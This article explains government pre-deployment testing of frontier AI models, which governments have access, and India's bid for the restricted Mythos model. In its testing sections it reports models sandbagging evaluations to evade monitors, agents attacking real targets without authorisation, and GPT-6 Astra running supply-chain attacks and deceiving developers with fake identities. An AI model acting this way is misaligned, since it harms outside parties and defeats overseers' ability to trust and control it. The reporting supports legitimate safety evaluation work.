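# Exclusion of Global South governments from pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models

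## What pre-deployment testing is and which governments can do it

Pre-deployment testing means examining an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it to the public. Developers do most of this testing, but since late 2023 a few governments have also done some through safety institutes, state bodies that evaluate advanced AI models. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of these models come from companies in the United States.

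The governments that test are mostly rich and allied with the United States. There is no public evidence that any government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia has examined a leading American model before its release, although people in those regions use the models and are affected by their failures. India, African governments and states speaking at the United Nations have asked for a larger role. Their requests vary, and people in the debate often conflate several things called "access".

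Both leading institutes have changed their names. The British institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026.

### How a government tests an unreleased model

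A test begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. These agreements are voluntary in Britain, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted in October 2026. The American scheme is also voluntary. Since no law in either country compels developers to take part, each developer decides which models to offer, in what version and for how long, and can stop taking part.

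A test can make a model look safer than it is if the testers have too little time or let the model use too few tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Outsiders cannot always tell how much time the testers had. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the date the American developer Anthropic announced the model, 7 April 2026, but not the date the institute received it. The institute let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens in each simulated attack. Performance was still rising at that limit, and the institute expected further gains beyond it.

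The minimum access a developer can offer is ordinary queries, where testers send prompts and read the replies as a customer would. This is enough to probe safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) follows four experts in London who tried to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax and turned to a custom algorithm when it refused.

Testers can learn more from a version of a model with some safeguards turned off. Developers often add classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous activity. A test with the classifiers running measures the product the public will get, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. OpenAI explained in an account of outside cyber tests of its models that AISI had disabled the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason. AISI had also given the model live internet access so that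 it could download tools as a human attacker would.

Testers may also want internal material, such as the company's own results or the model's written reasoning, because the model's replies alone may not be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected.

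The fullest form of access is a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. There is no public evidence that an American company has given a foreign government the weights of an unreleased frontier model. Once an open-weight model is released, governments do not need permission to get its weights, because anyone may download them. AISI's list of its 2026 work includes a joint test with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

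Testers mostly ask about a few severe dangers. In biology and chemistry, they ask whether the model gives someone without expert training real help towards making a weapon. In cybersecurity, they ask what systems it can break into. AISI gave Mythos Preview "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level. AISI then set it a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, so the result is evidence that the model can attack weakly defended systems but doesn't show whether it can attack well-defended ones.

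The other major subject of testing is loss of control. Testers check whether a model, without being asked, exceeds its instructions, hides its actions or undermines the people who oversee it.

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings inform the institute's dealings with companies, national security partners and international counterparts. The developer can then repair a safeguard or change its release plans, but it doesn't have to, because a voluntary agreement gives the institute no veto. Some findings become public later, in the developer's system card or in a report by the institute.

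### A test from start to publication: GPT-6 Astra

A series of accidents led to the British test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the better documented cases of 2026. Over the summer, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had attacked real targets during cybersecurity evaluations. One of these accidents occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had run a single challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled.

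AISI then tested whether the new model, Astra, would do the same when its only task was to complete a cyber evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the method. The institute tested the model before its public release and switched off its cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them. To avoid another accident, it used a tool called Petri, in which other language models simulate the computer systems. When the tested model issued a command, a simulator returned the kind of output that a real machine might, so no command reached a live system.

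The institute ran the same exercise on two earlier OpenAI models, watching in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that the target relies on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The institute then tightened its instructions to allow attacks only on a named set of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed a supply-chain attack. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated.

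OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card that ranked the two newest models in the opposite order. In the company's own tests, Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's and the institute's results can both be right, since everyday coding differs a good deal from a hacking exercise with the classifiers off. The difference shows what an outside tester can add, because the institute chose a setting in which the newer model did worse.

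When GPT-6 Astra came out, Gooding was already writing about scope violations in independent tests in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The institute published its own account, with a technical report, on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Its main caveat was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. The institute thought it possible, but no more than possible, that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

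### Four kinds of access

What the British institute had in this case was evaluator access: permission to test an unreleased model in order to judge its risks.

Early defensive access is permission to use a restricted model to find and repair weaknesses in one's own software. Anthropic offered it with Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it set up an initiative, Project Glasswing, worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (2026) names Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business AWS among the companies that joined. Nobody has asked these partners to judge whether the model is fit for release.

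Results access means receiving test findings without access to the model. The "international counterparts" in the British factsheet have this to some degree, as does Australia, whose safety institute agreed with AISI in May 2026 to share research findings. A government with results access sees only what the tester chose to test and share. It cannot ask the model its own questions, for example in Swahili or Bengali, or check whether the tester tried hard enough.

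Voice means having a part in deciding what evaluators test, how they test it and what counts as a failure. The clearest example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of ten government bodies that compares evaluation methods. In February 2026, the Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). Kenya is a member, which gives it a say in how evaluators should measure models but no right to access them.

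Having a say in the Network, being able to use a model and having a role in testing it do not always go together. In September 2026 Britain coordinated the Network and had as much say in it as any state, while the White House was asking American companies to keep their new models from British testers. Apple could use Mythos Preview for defence but had no public role in evaluating it.

The arguments for these forms of involvement also differ. If a national bank repaired hundreds of flaws with a restricted model, that would be good evidence for wider defensive access, but it wouldn't show whether one more government tester would catch a danger that the existing testers missed. The risks differ too. An attacker could use a model with its classifiers off to break into a network, but couldn't do that with a published percentage. The argument against handing over such a model therefore doesn't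 apply to sharing the percentage, or to offering a seat on the body that decides how to calculate it.

### The American and British arrangements

The United States has jurisdiction over the companies but has so far relied on their consent. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had completed the framework for testing the models' hacking abilities.

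CAISSI plays a role in that framework, but its position is unsettled. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. A month later, an Associated Press investigation, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The ABC News version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Countries that rely on published American findings therefore lose access to the centre's results.

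Britain has the longest public record of testing and no large developer of its own, which makes it a useful test case for how secure voluntary access is. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1.

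The interruption was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models for UK testing*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Accounts differ on how binding the American position had been. The Business Times calls it a request, while NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes a policy that required White House approval. In either case, a foreign tester needed the goodwill of both the developer and the American government. Narayan said that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

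On 1 December, Britain's AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in which both models attacked a simulated, well-secured company network, again with their cyber safeguards disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. A set-up error had started both models further inside the network than the researchers intended. The tests show that the institute had deep access to both models, but the publication does not establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra was still unreleased at the time.

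The news from October to early December 2026 was about restoring Britain's place in pre-release testing. No agreement to admit a new government became publicly known in that period.

### The European Union's legal power

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives this power to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026. The Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has demanded leave this unclear. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts.

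For either purpose, the Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The British and American institutes have no comparable powers.

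The power covers models on the EU market, so it chiefly lets the Commission examine a model after the developer has put it on sale. If a developer keeps a model out of Europe, as Anthropic apparently did with Mythos 5.1 in September, the Commission can do little. The Act has one requirement that can apply before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of training computation above which the Act presumes systemic risk. This notice gives the Commission information about the model but does not let it test the model. Britain has no legal right to see models, but it often sees them earlier than the Commission can require.

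### Who holds what in December 2026

In the table, "unknown" means there is no public evidence that a government has access, which does not prove that it has none. Under "voice", a voluntary agreement means membership of the Network.

| Government | Evaluator access | Early defensive access | Results access | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary agreement | Unknown | Voluntary agreement: exchange with the UK since 2024 | Voluntary agreement: founder |
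| United Kingdom | Voluntary agreement: in doubt in September 2026, restored in October | Reported: two government pilots with frontier AI, models not named | Voluntary agreement: exchange with the US since 2024 | Voluntary agreement: coordinator |
| European Union | Legal right over models on the EU market; before release, unknown | Unknown | Legal right to demand documents and information | Voluntary agreement |
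| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Voluntary agreement |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Voluntary agreement |
| Singapore | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Voluntary agreement |
| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Voluntary agreement with the UK institute | Voluntary agreement |
| Canada | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; partnership with the UK institute since 2024 | Voluntary agreement |
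| France | Unknown; the EU's legal right belongs to the Commission | Unknown | Unknown; research partnership with the UK institute since 2024 | Voluntary agreement |
| Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Voluntary agreement |
| India | Unknown | Reported: has sought access to Claude Mythos | Unknown | Unknown; not a Network member |
| Brazil | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; not a Network member |
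| China | Legal right over domestic services; for American models, unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; not a Network member |

The entry for China reflects its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which require providers of services to the public that can influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures give Beijing no authority over a model that an American company does not offer in China.

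Some rich countries also appear to lack evaluator access. Japan, Canada and Australia are wealthy US allies with their own safety institutes, but no public evidence shows that any of them tests American models before release. On the public record, their access is the same as Kenya's. They do have more money, more staff and closer ties to the British institute, which would help if they were invited to test.

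### What "Global South" covers

"Global South" is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Kenya, India and Brazil count under any definition. The term does not follow latitude, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, but not Australia. The closest thing to a membership list is the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations that has grown to more than 130 members.

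Singapore is harder to classify. It belongs to the Group of 77, but it is one of the richest countries in the world, runs a safety institute and is a member of the Network. The Global South has two of the Network's ten seats if Singapore is counted alongside Kenya, and one if it is not.

China often speaks with the Group of 77 and describes itself as a developing country. Its companies build models that the British and American institutes think worth testing, and Chinese law allows the government to examine those models. If China counts as part of the Global South, then at least one Global South government can test a highly capable model before release. But no Global South government is publicly known to test American models before release.

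Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also belong to the Group of 77, but they could pay for an institute and the computing power to run it. The argument that poverty excludes governments from testing therefore does not apply to them, though an argument based on dependence on American companies may. Claims about what the Global South lacks are most reliable for countries such as Kenya, India and Brazil, although Kenya has a seat in the Network and India and Brazil do not.

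## How the international network of safety institutes chose its members

No published rule explains why Kenya is a member of the Network while India and Brazil are not. The founding governments issued a statement of intent, a mission statement and several press releases in 2024, but none of these documents gives admission criteria or an application procedure. They do show when each country joined or dropped off the list, which is enough to test the usual explanations, although the reason for most of the absences remains unknown.

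### From Seoul to San Francisco

The idea for the network took shape at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK Government. They announced an ambition to build a network "among key partners" but did not define the term. The signatories might share information about models, develop evaluations together and monitor harms, but they did not commit to any of this.

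Most governments at the summit were not in this group. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, the ten countries and the EU signed on the first day, while 27 countries and the EU later backed a text on severe AI risks.

That same day, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, gave the closest thing to a description of eligible members. She promised to help launch a network of safety institutes and other government-backed scientific offices that worked on AI safety and were committed to international cooperation. The network would build on the American institute's existing partnerships with its counterparts in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the EU's AI Office. Raimondo also gave a political aim in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, saying that the rules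 for AI should come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". This shows whom the American government had in mind, but there is no evidence that the other founders adopted it as a test.

Kenya first appeared on the list of members in September 2024, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The list had ten members, with Kenya added and Germany and Italy no longer included. Each member would send experts from its safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", and Raimondo spoke of coordinating with "allies and like-minded partners". The United States hosted the first meeting and published the list, so it probably had a large part in the selection, but no public record shows how the governments chose the members.

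The ten members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, called them "initial members" in its summary of the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The word "initial" suggests that the founders expected others to join. The US institute became the first chair, and the members still had to discuss how to govern the Network.

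The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Under inclusion, the members planned to share information and technical tools with countries in every region and at every level of development, but the plan gave them no way to join the Network. NIST reported that scientists from governments outside the Network attended the launch meeting, and that the US aid agency USAID set aside $3.8 million for AI safety research and training in its partner countries.

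Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible to join, or for making any other decision. They thought the Network was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, asked whether the Network would stay closed or admit any country that wanted to join. It recommended openness, provided newcomers first showed some minimum of expertise and capacity. There is no public evidence that the members ever adopted this condition or any other.

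### Whether a country needed an institute

Some founding members had no safety institute, so the lack of one does not by itself explain why other countries were absent. Shortly before the launch, CSIS noted that neither Kenya nor Australia had said whether it would create an institute. France had only a joint evaluation programme run by two research bodies. France founded its institute in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025, a year after becoming a member.

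| Government | Endorsed the Seoul Statement | Safety institute at the launch | Member since the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, the AI Office | Yes |
| Canada, South Korea | Yes | Yes, founded the same month | Yes |
| France | Yes | No, founded January 2025 | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | No, announced November 2025 | Yes |
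| Kenya | No | None announced | Yes |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | None known | Only through the EU |
| India | No | No, announced January 2025 | No |
| China | No | No official national institute | No |
| Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa, Indonesia | No | None known | No |

Signing the Seoul statement predicts membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes better than having an institute does. Nine of the eleven signatories became members, and Kenya was the only member that had not signed. Three members had no institute. This suggests that the Network grew out of a diplomatic group, which then looked for technical bodies to represent it. The founders' wording allowed for members without institutes. In September the United States had asked for a "scientific office", but by November the Network described its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", which need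 not do science.

### Kenya's seat, and Germany's and Italy's absence

A diplomat, Philip Thigo, represented Kenya at the launch, according to the Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. He was the president's special envoy on technology. The UN secretary-general had also appointed him to an advisory board on AI in 2023, according to ECOSOC's *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo* (2025).

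Kwame Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, makes the fullest argument about why Kenya succeeded. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, he credits deliberate diplomacy. In March 2024, Kenya created the envoy's post, the first of its kind in Africa, and co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Both steps came before the September list, so they could have helped. Opoku also credits Kenya's national AI strategy, but the government launched it in March 2025, four months after the San Francisco meeting. The finished strategy therefore cannot have been a reason for Kenya's selection, although work on it had begun in April 2024.

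All this makes Kenya a plausible choice but doesn't show why the founders chose it. They may have done so because they wanted an African member, since their mission statement stresses cultural and linguistic diversity, and because Kenya had a senior official ready to attend. Opoku advises other African governments to seek membership instead of waiting for an invitation, but it isn't publicly known whether Kenya asked to join or the founders approached it.

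According to Adan and colleagues, Germany and Italy take part only through the European Union. That doesn't fully explain their position, because France is also in the EU and has its own seat. France had an evaluation programme, while CSIS listed no German or Italian counterpart among existing or planned institutes. This may be why only France received a seat, though Kenya became a member without a programme. CSIS wrote that Kenya would be the final member "instead" of Germany and Italy, which could suggest that it replaced them, but no founding document links the decisions.

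Germany and Italy lose little in practice by not having their own seats, because the European Commission's AI Office represents the EU in the Network and gives them an indirect voice. India and Brazil have no comparable representative.

### India, China and the other absent countries

India had no institute when the Network began. Its government was still consulting companies and universities about one in October 2024 and announced it on 30 January 2025. This may explain India's absence at the launch, though Kenya joined without an institute. It cannot explain why India remained outside afterwards. Early in 2026 the members arranged to meet at the India AI Impact Summit, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, although India was still not a member. The public record does not show whether India has ever applied, or received and declined an invitation.

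Even less is known about Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. None of them endorsed the Seoul Statement, and none was among the existing partners that Raimondo named. They could have lacked interest, staff or an invitation. Nobody has published evidence showing which explanation is right, so claims that the Network rejected any of the four, or that they chose to stay away, go beyond what is known.

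The case that politics decided membership is stronger for China. China had attended the Bletchley summit, and Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called it "notable by its absence" from the list. China had no official national institute, but Adan and colleagues pointed to several Chinese bodies that did similar work. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab had built a widely used evaluation platform, and a think tank inside the industry ministry ran its own evaluations. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist full Chinese membership because of American concern about how China might misuse AI.

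American statements also suggest that the United States would not want China in the Network. Raimondo's "like-minded partners" probably did not include China, and the language did not soften under the next administration. In February 2026 NIST wrote that the US centre takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This is one member's purpose, not a rule of the Network. But CSIS observed that the members worked by consensus or by opting in because they had no other arrangement. If they decide on new members by consensus, an American objection would be enough to keep China out. No government has publicly said that it objected to China joining.

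### A new name and the same ten members

The members renamed the Network in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego, held alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They dropped "safety" from the name and added "measurement", "evaluation" and "science". Britain took on the new role of Network Coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a sharper focus on the science of evaluation and listed the same ten members as in 2024.

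They met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference. By then they had completed their first best-practice document, a guide for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies or governments. It covers how to choose a benchmark, how to make results from different tests comparable, and how to draw out a model's best performance. Singapore's institute also published its own paper on testing whole AI systems, Canada's published one on what evaluators should disclose, and France's published one on priorities for evaluators with little money, time or access. France's paper would be useful to a small new institute anywhere, and non-members can read it.

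UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute's account of the Seoul meeting, again names the ten "initial" members of 2024. No other member is publicly known to have joined since.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) instead counts eleven members and places two of them, Kenya and Singapore, in the Global South. The figure may come from the eleven signatories in Seoul, but Kenya was not one of them. Adding Kenya makes twelve, and removing Germany and Italy leaves ten, the number in both the mission statement and the coordinator's latest list. NIST refers to "ten countries", although one of the ten is the European Union.

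### Is it a club of rich Western states?

The Network's ten members are mostly rich governments on good terms with Washington. All except Kenya are rich, and Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are treaty allies of the United States. Critics sometimes describe the Network as a club of rich Western states, but only six members are Western (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, the United Kingdom and the United States). The other four are Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

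There is more support for calling the Network a "club", since it has no published process for joining and its membership hasn't grown in two years. Influence within it has also been uneven from the start. Adan and colleagues noted that in 2024 the British and American institutes did the work of a secretariat. Experts from those two institutes and Singapore's led the first joint test that year. CSIS argued that members who contribute more money, staff and expertise should have more say, and that the United States should lead because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies. Under that principle, Kenya could remain a member indefinitely and still have little influence over decisions.

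The members have, however, taken up at least one concern that matters a great deal outside the West. According to UK AISI, their shared principles in early 2026 included testing across languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. It isn't clear how much Kenya influenced this, but the interest did not depend on Kenya alone, since Singapore had helped lead a multilingual test before the launch.

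Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the institutes concentrate on what frontier models might do and have no mandate to examine the AI systems that already score patients, jobseekers and families in poorer countries. Admitting Brazil or Nigeria would not by itself change that, but it would let those governments argue for different priorities inside the network.

### Why membership does not bring access to unreleased models

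Membership in the Network gives a government a voice in its discussions but not access to models for testing. Developers grant that access through agreements with particular institutes, and some of these agreements were already being arranged before the Network first met. In August 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was working on an agreement to give the US institute early access to its next model. According to CSIS, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said it had commitments from all the leading developers to work with it on tests. These commitments were to the US institute and gave the other nine members no rights.

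Adan and colleagues considered whether developers should give unreleased models to the Network as a whole. They thought this would allow more institutes to test the models and save companies from negotiating with each institute separately, but they advised against it for the time being. If technical details leaked from a member with weaker computer security, they could help others copy a dangerous system. Companies would also want to choose whom they dealt with, particularly since the EU's AI Office can regulate them and most other members cannot. The Network had no means of making a company comply, whereas the American and British governments could put pressure on developers with operations in their countries.

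The Network's first joint test fits this division. The institutes used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, so they needed no special permission. The US government kept the most sensitive testing within its own agencies. On the day the Network began, it set up a separate taskforce to test advanced models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to NIST, the taskforce's members came from American bodies including the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency.

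Members cannot count on seeing one another's results either. The mission statement provides for sharing findings from national evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision with whoever holds them. Adan and colleagues warned that developers might be less willing to sign testing agreements if they knew the results would be shared more widely, and that governments might not want to share findings on cyberattacks with every member. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute's paper of July 2026 argues for as much openness as possible but also supports withholding details that could help someone misuse a model.

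Britain's role as coordinator of the Network did not protect its access when the White House intervened in September 2026. A government also does not need to be a member to obtain access. The founding documents do not prevent a non-member such as India from reaching its own agreement with a developer, though the developer must be willing and Washington must not object.

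## India's demand for access to restricted models

For most of 2026, Indian officials sought early defensive access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic had kept from the public, so that they could repair India's software. India's national cyber agency had the model by early November, about seven months after the first companies got it. There is no public record of India asking to test an unreleased model for its dangers or to join the Network.

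### What India signed in February

India set out its position on AI at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi two months before Mythos appeared. The summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists 92 endorsers, including the United States, China, Brazil and all ten members of the Network.

Most of the declaration is about spreading the use of AI. Under the heading "Democratizing AI Resources", the endorsers call for affordable access so that every country can develop and deploy the technology. In a short passage on security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy. They also welcome a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may adapt. A government could run those benchmarks on a model that is already on sale, but the Commons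 does not give it access to unreleased models.

The declaration contains nothing on pre-deployment testing, safety institutes or the Network, even though the Network's members had arranged to meet at the same summit. This omission is only weak evidence of what India wanted, because a text with 92 endorsers tends to contain only what all of them would sign. Mohan (2026) points out in *India and the United States* that the White House in particular rejected treaty-based approaches to global AI governance. India may have wanted stronger language and given it up, but no published draft shows that it tried.

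On 20 February, the day after the declaration's date, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in the IT ministry, signed for India, according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026). He later became the public voice of India's effort to get Mythos. The group began in December 2025 with seven signatories, and ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 by August.

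The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers AI models as well as chips. Its signatories encourage partnerships on "frontier foundation models" and pledge to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. They also stress the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access". The declaration does not define a trusted partner or set out a procedure for deciding which access is undue, so American officials could cite it to justify either giving India a model or withholding one.

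India and the United States also issued a bilateral statement the same day, reprinted in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026). The two governments wanted to leave behind "the paralysis of fear" and promised regulation that favours innovation. They mention testing once, saying that builders and startups should be able to "test, deploy, and scale rapidly", which refers to companies trying out their own products. The statement does not provide for either government to examine a model.

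In Mohan's view, India was deliberately speaking about global governance at the summit while building its own capabilities through a technology partnership with Washington, since no other partner could offer comparable computing power. Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, told Arab News that membership of Pax Silica could give Indian firms preferential access to models and would give India influence. Mythos tested that expectation less than seven weeks later.

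### The request for "equitable" access

In April, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their code before attackers had a comparable tool. Indian newspapers put the number at about 40, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives roughly 50. The organisations included JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, but no Indian company.

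Indian ministers first treated Mythos as a threat. According to Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met the heads of the country's banks, told them to strengthen their defences, and later spoke of a danger "as big as a threat of war". On 26 April the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cyber agency, issued an advisory about such models. CERT-In told companies to assume attackers could exploit a critical flaw in widely used software "within hours, not weeks", according to Business Standard's *Cert-In warns of Claude Mythos disruptions, issues guidelines for companies*.

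The banks had particular reason to worry because they must keep their systems running at all times, and so cannot patch them quickly, and because hundreds of millions of people depend on India's digital payments network. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* cites both as reasons the country was exposed.

The government also wanted access to the model. Mint, citing The Economic Times, reported in April that India was negotiating with the US administration for "equitable" access for Indian companies. Sitharaman confirmed that the IT ministry was talking to Washington, Anthropic and vendors that already had Mythos.

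"Equitable" seems to have meant both that Indian firms should have access to a tool that foreign firms were using and that the government should not favour one Indian company over another. The second aim was hard to reconcile with Glasswing, because Anthropic chose which organisations could take part.

Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, made a different argument in a letter to Anthropic. Indian companies' software supports systems around the world, so giving those companies access to Mythos would make other countries safer too, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. This argument was probably more persuasive to Anthropic. When the company later explained what its new partners had in common, it cited the damage that an attack on their code could do. For most of them, an attack could harm more than 100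 million people. Anthropic did not list fairness between countries among its criteria.

In May officials pressed Anthropic to host its models on servers in India, arguing that banks, telecoms companies and critical infrastructure could not rely on foreign servers. Anthropic gave no assurance that it would. Its India staff also held online meetings with the Finance Ministry, the IT ministry and CERT-In. An unnamed source quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026) said the government had first wanted to know whether Mythos was "a genuine technological leap" or whether the claims about it were exaggerated.

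That is the closest Indian officials are publicly known to have come to asking an evaluator's question. The British institute had investigated the same kind of question by running simulated attacks with the model. Indian officials asked the company in meetings, and nothing in the reports suggests that they asked for the model so they could answer the question themselves.

### A few Indian organisations join Glasswing

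On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received the model. The new partners included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications.

Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* cites a Financial Times list of 14 countries included in the expansion of access to Mythos. India was the only developing country on the list. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that fewer than ten Indian organisations, from both government and the private sector, received access.

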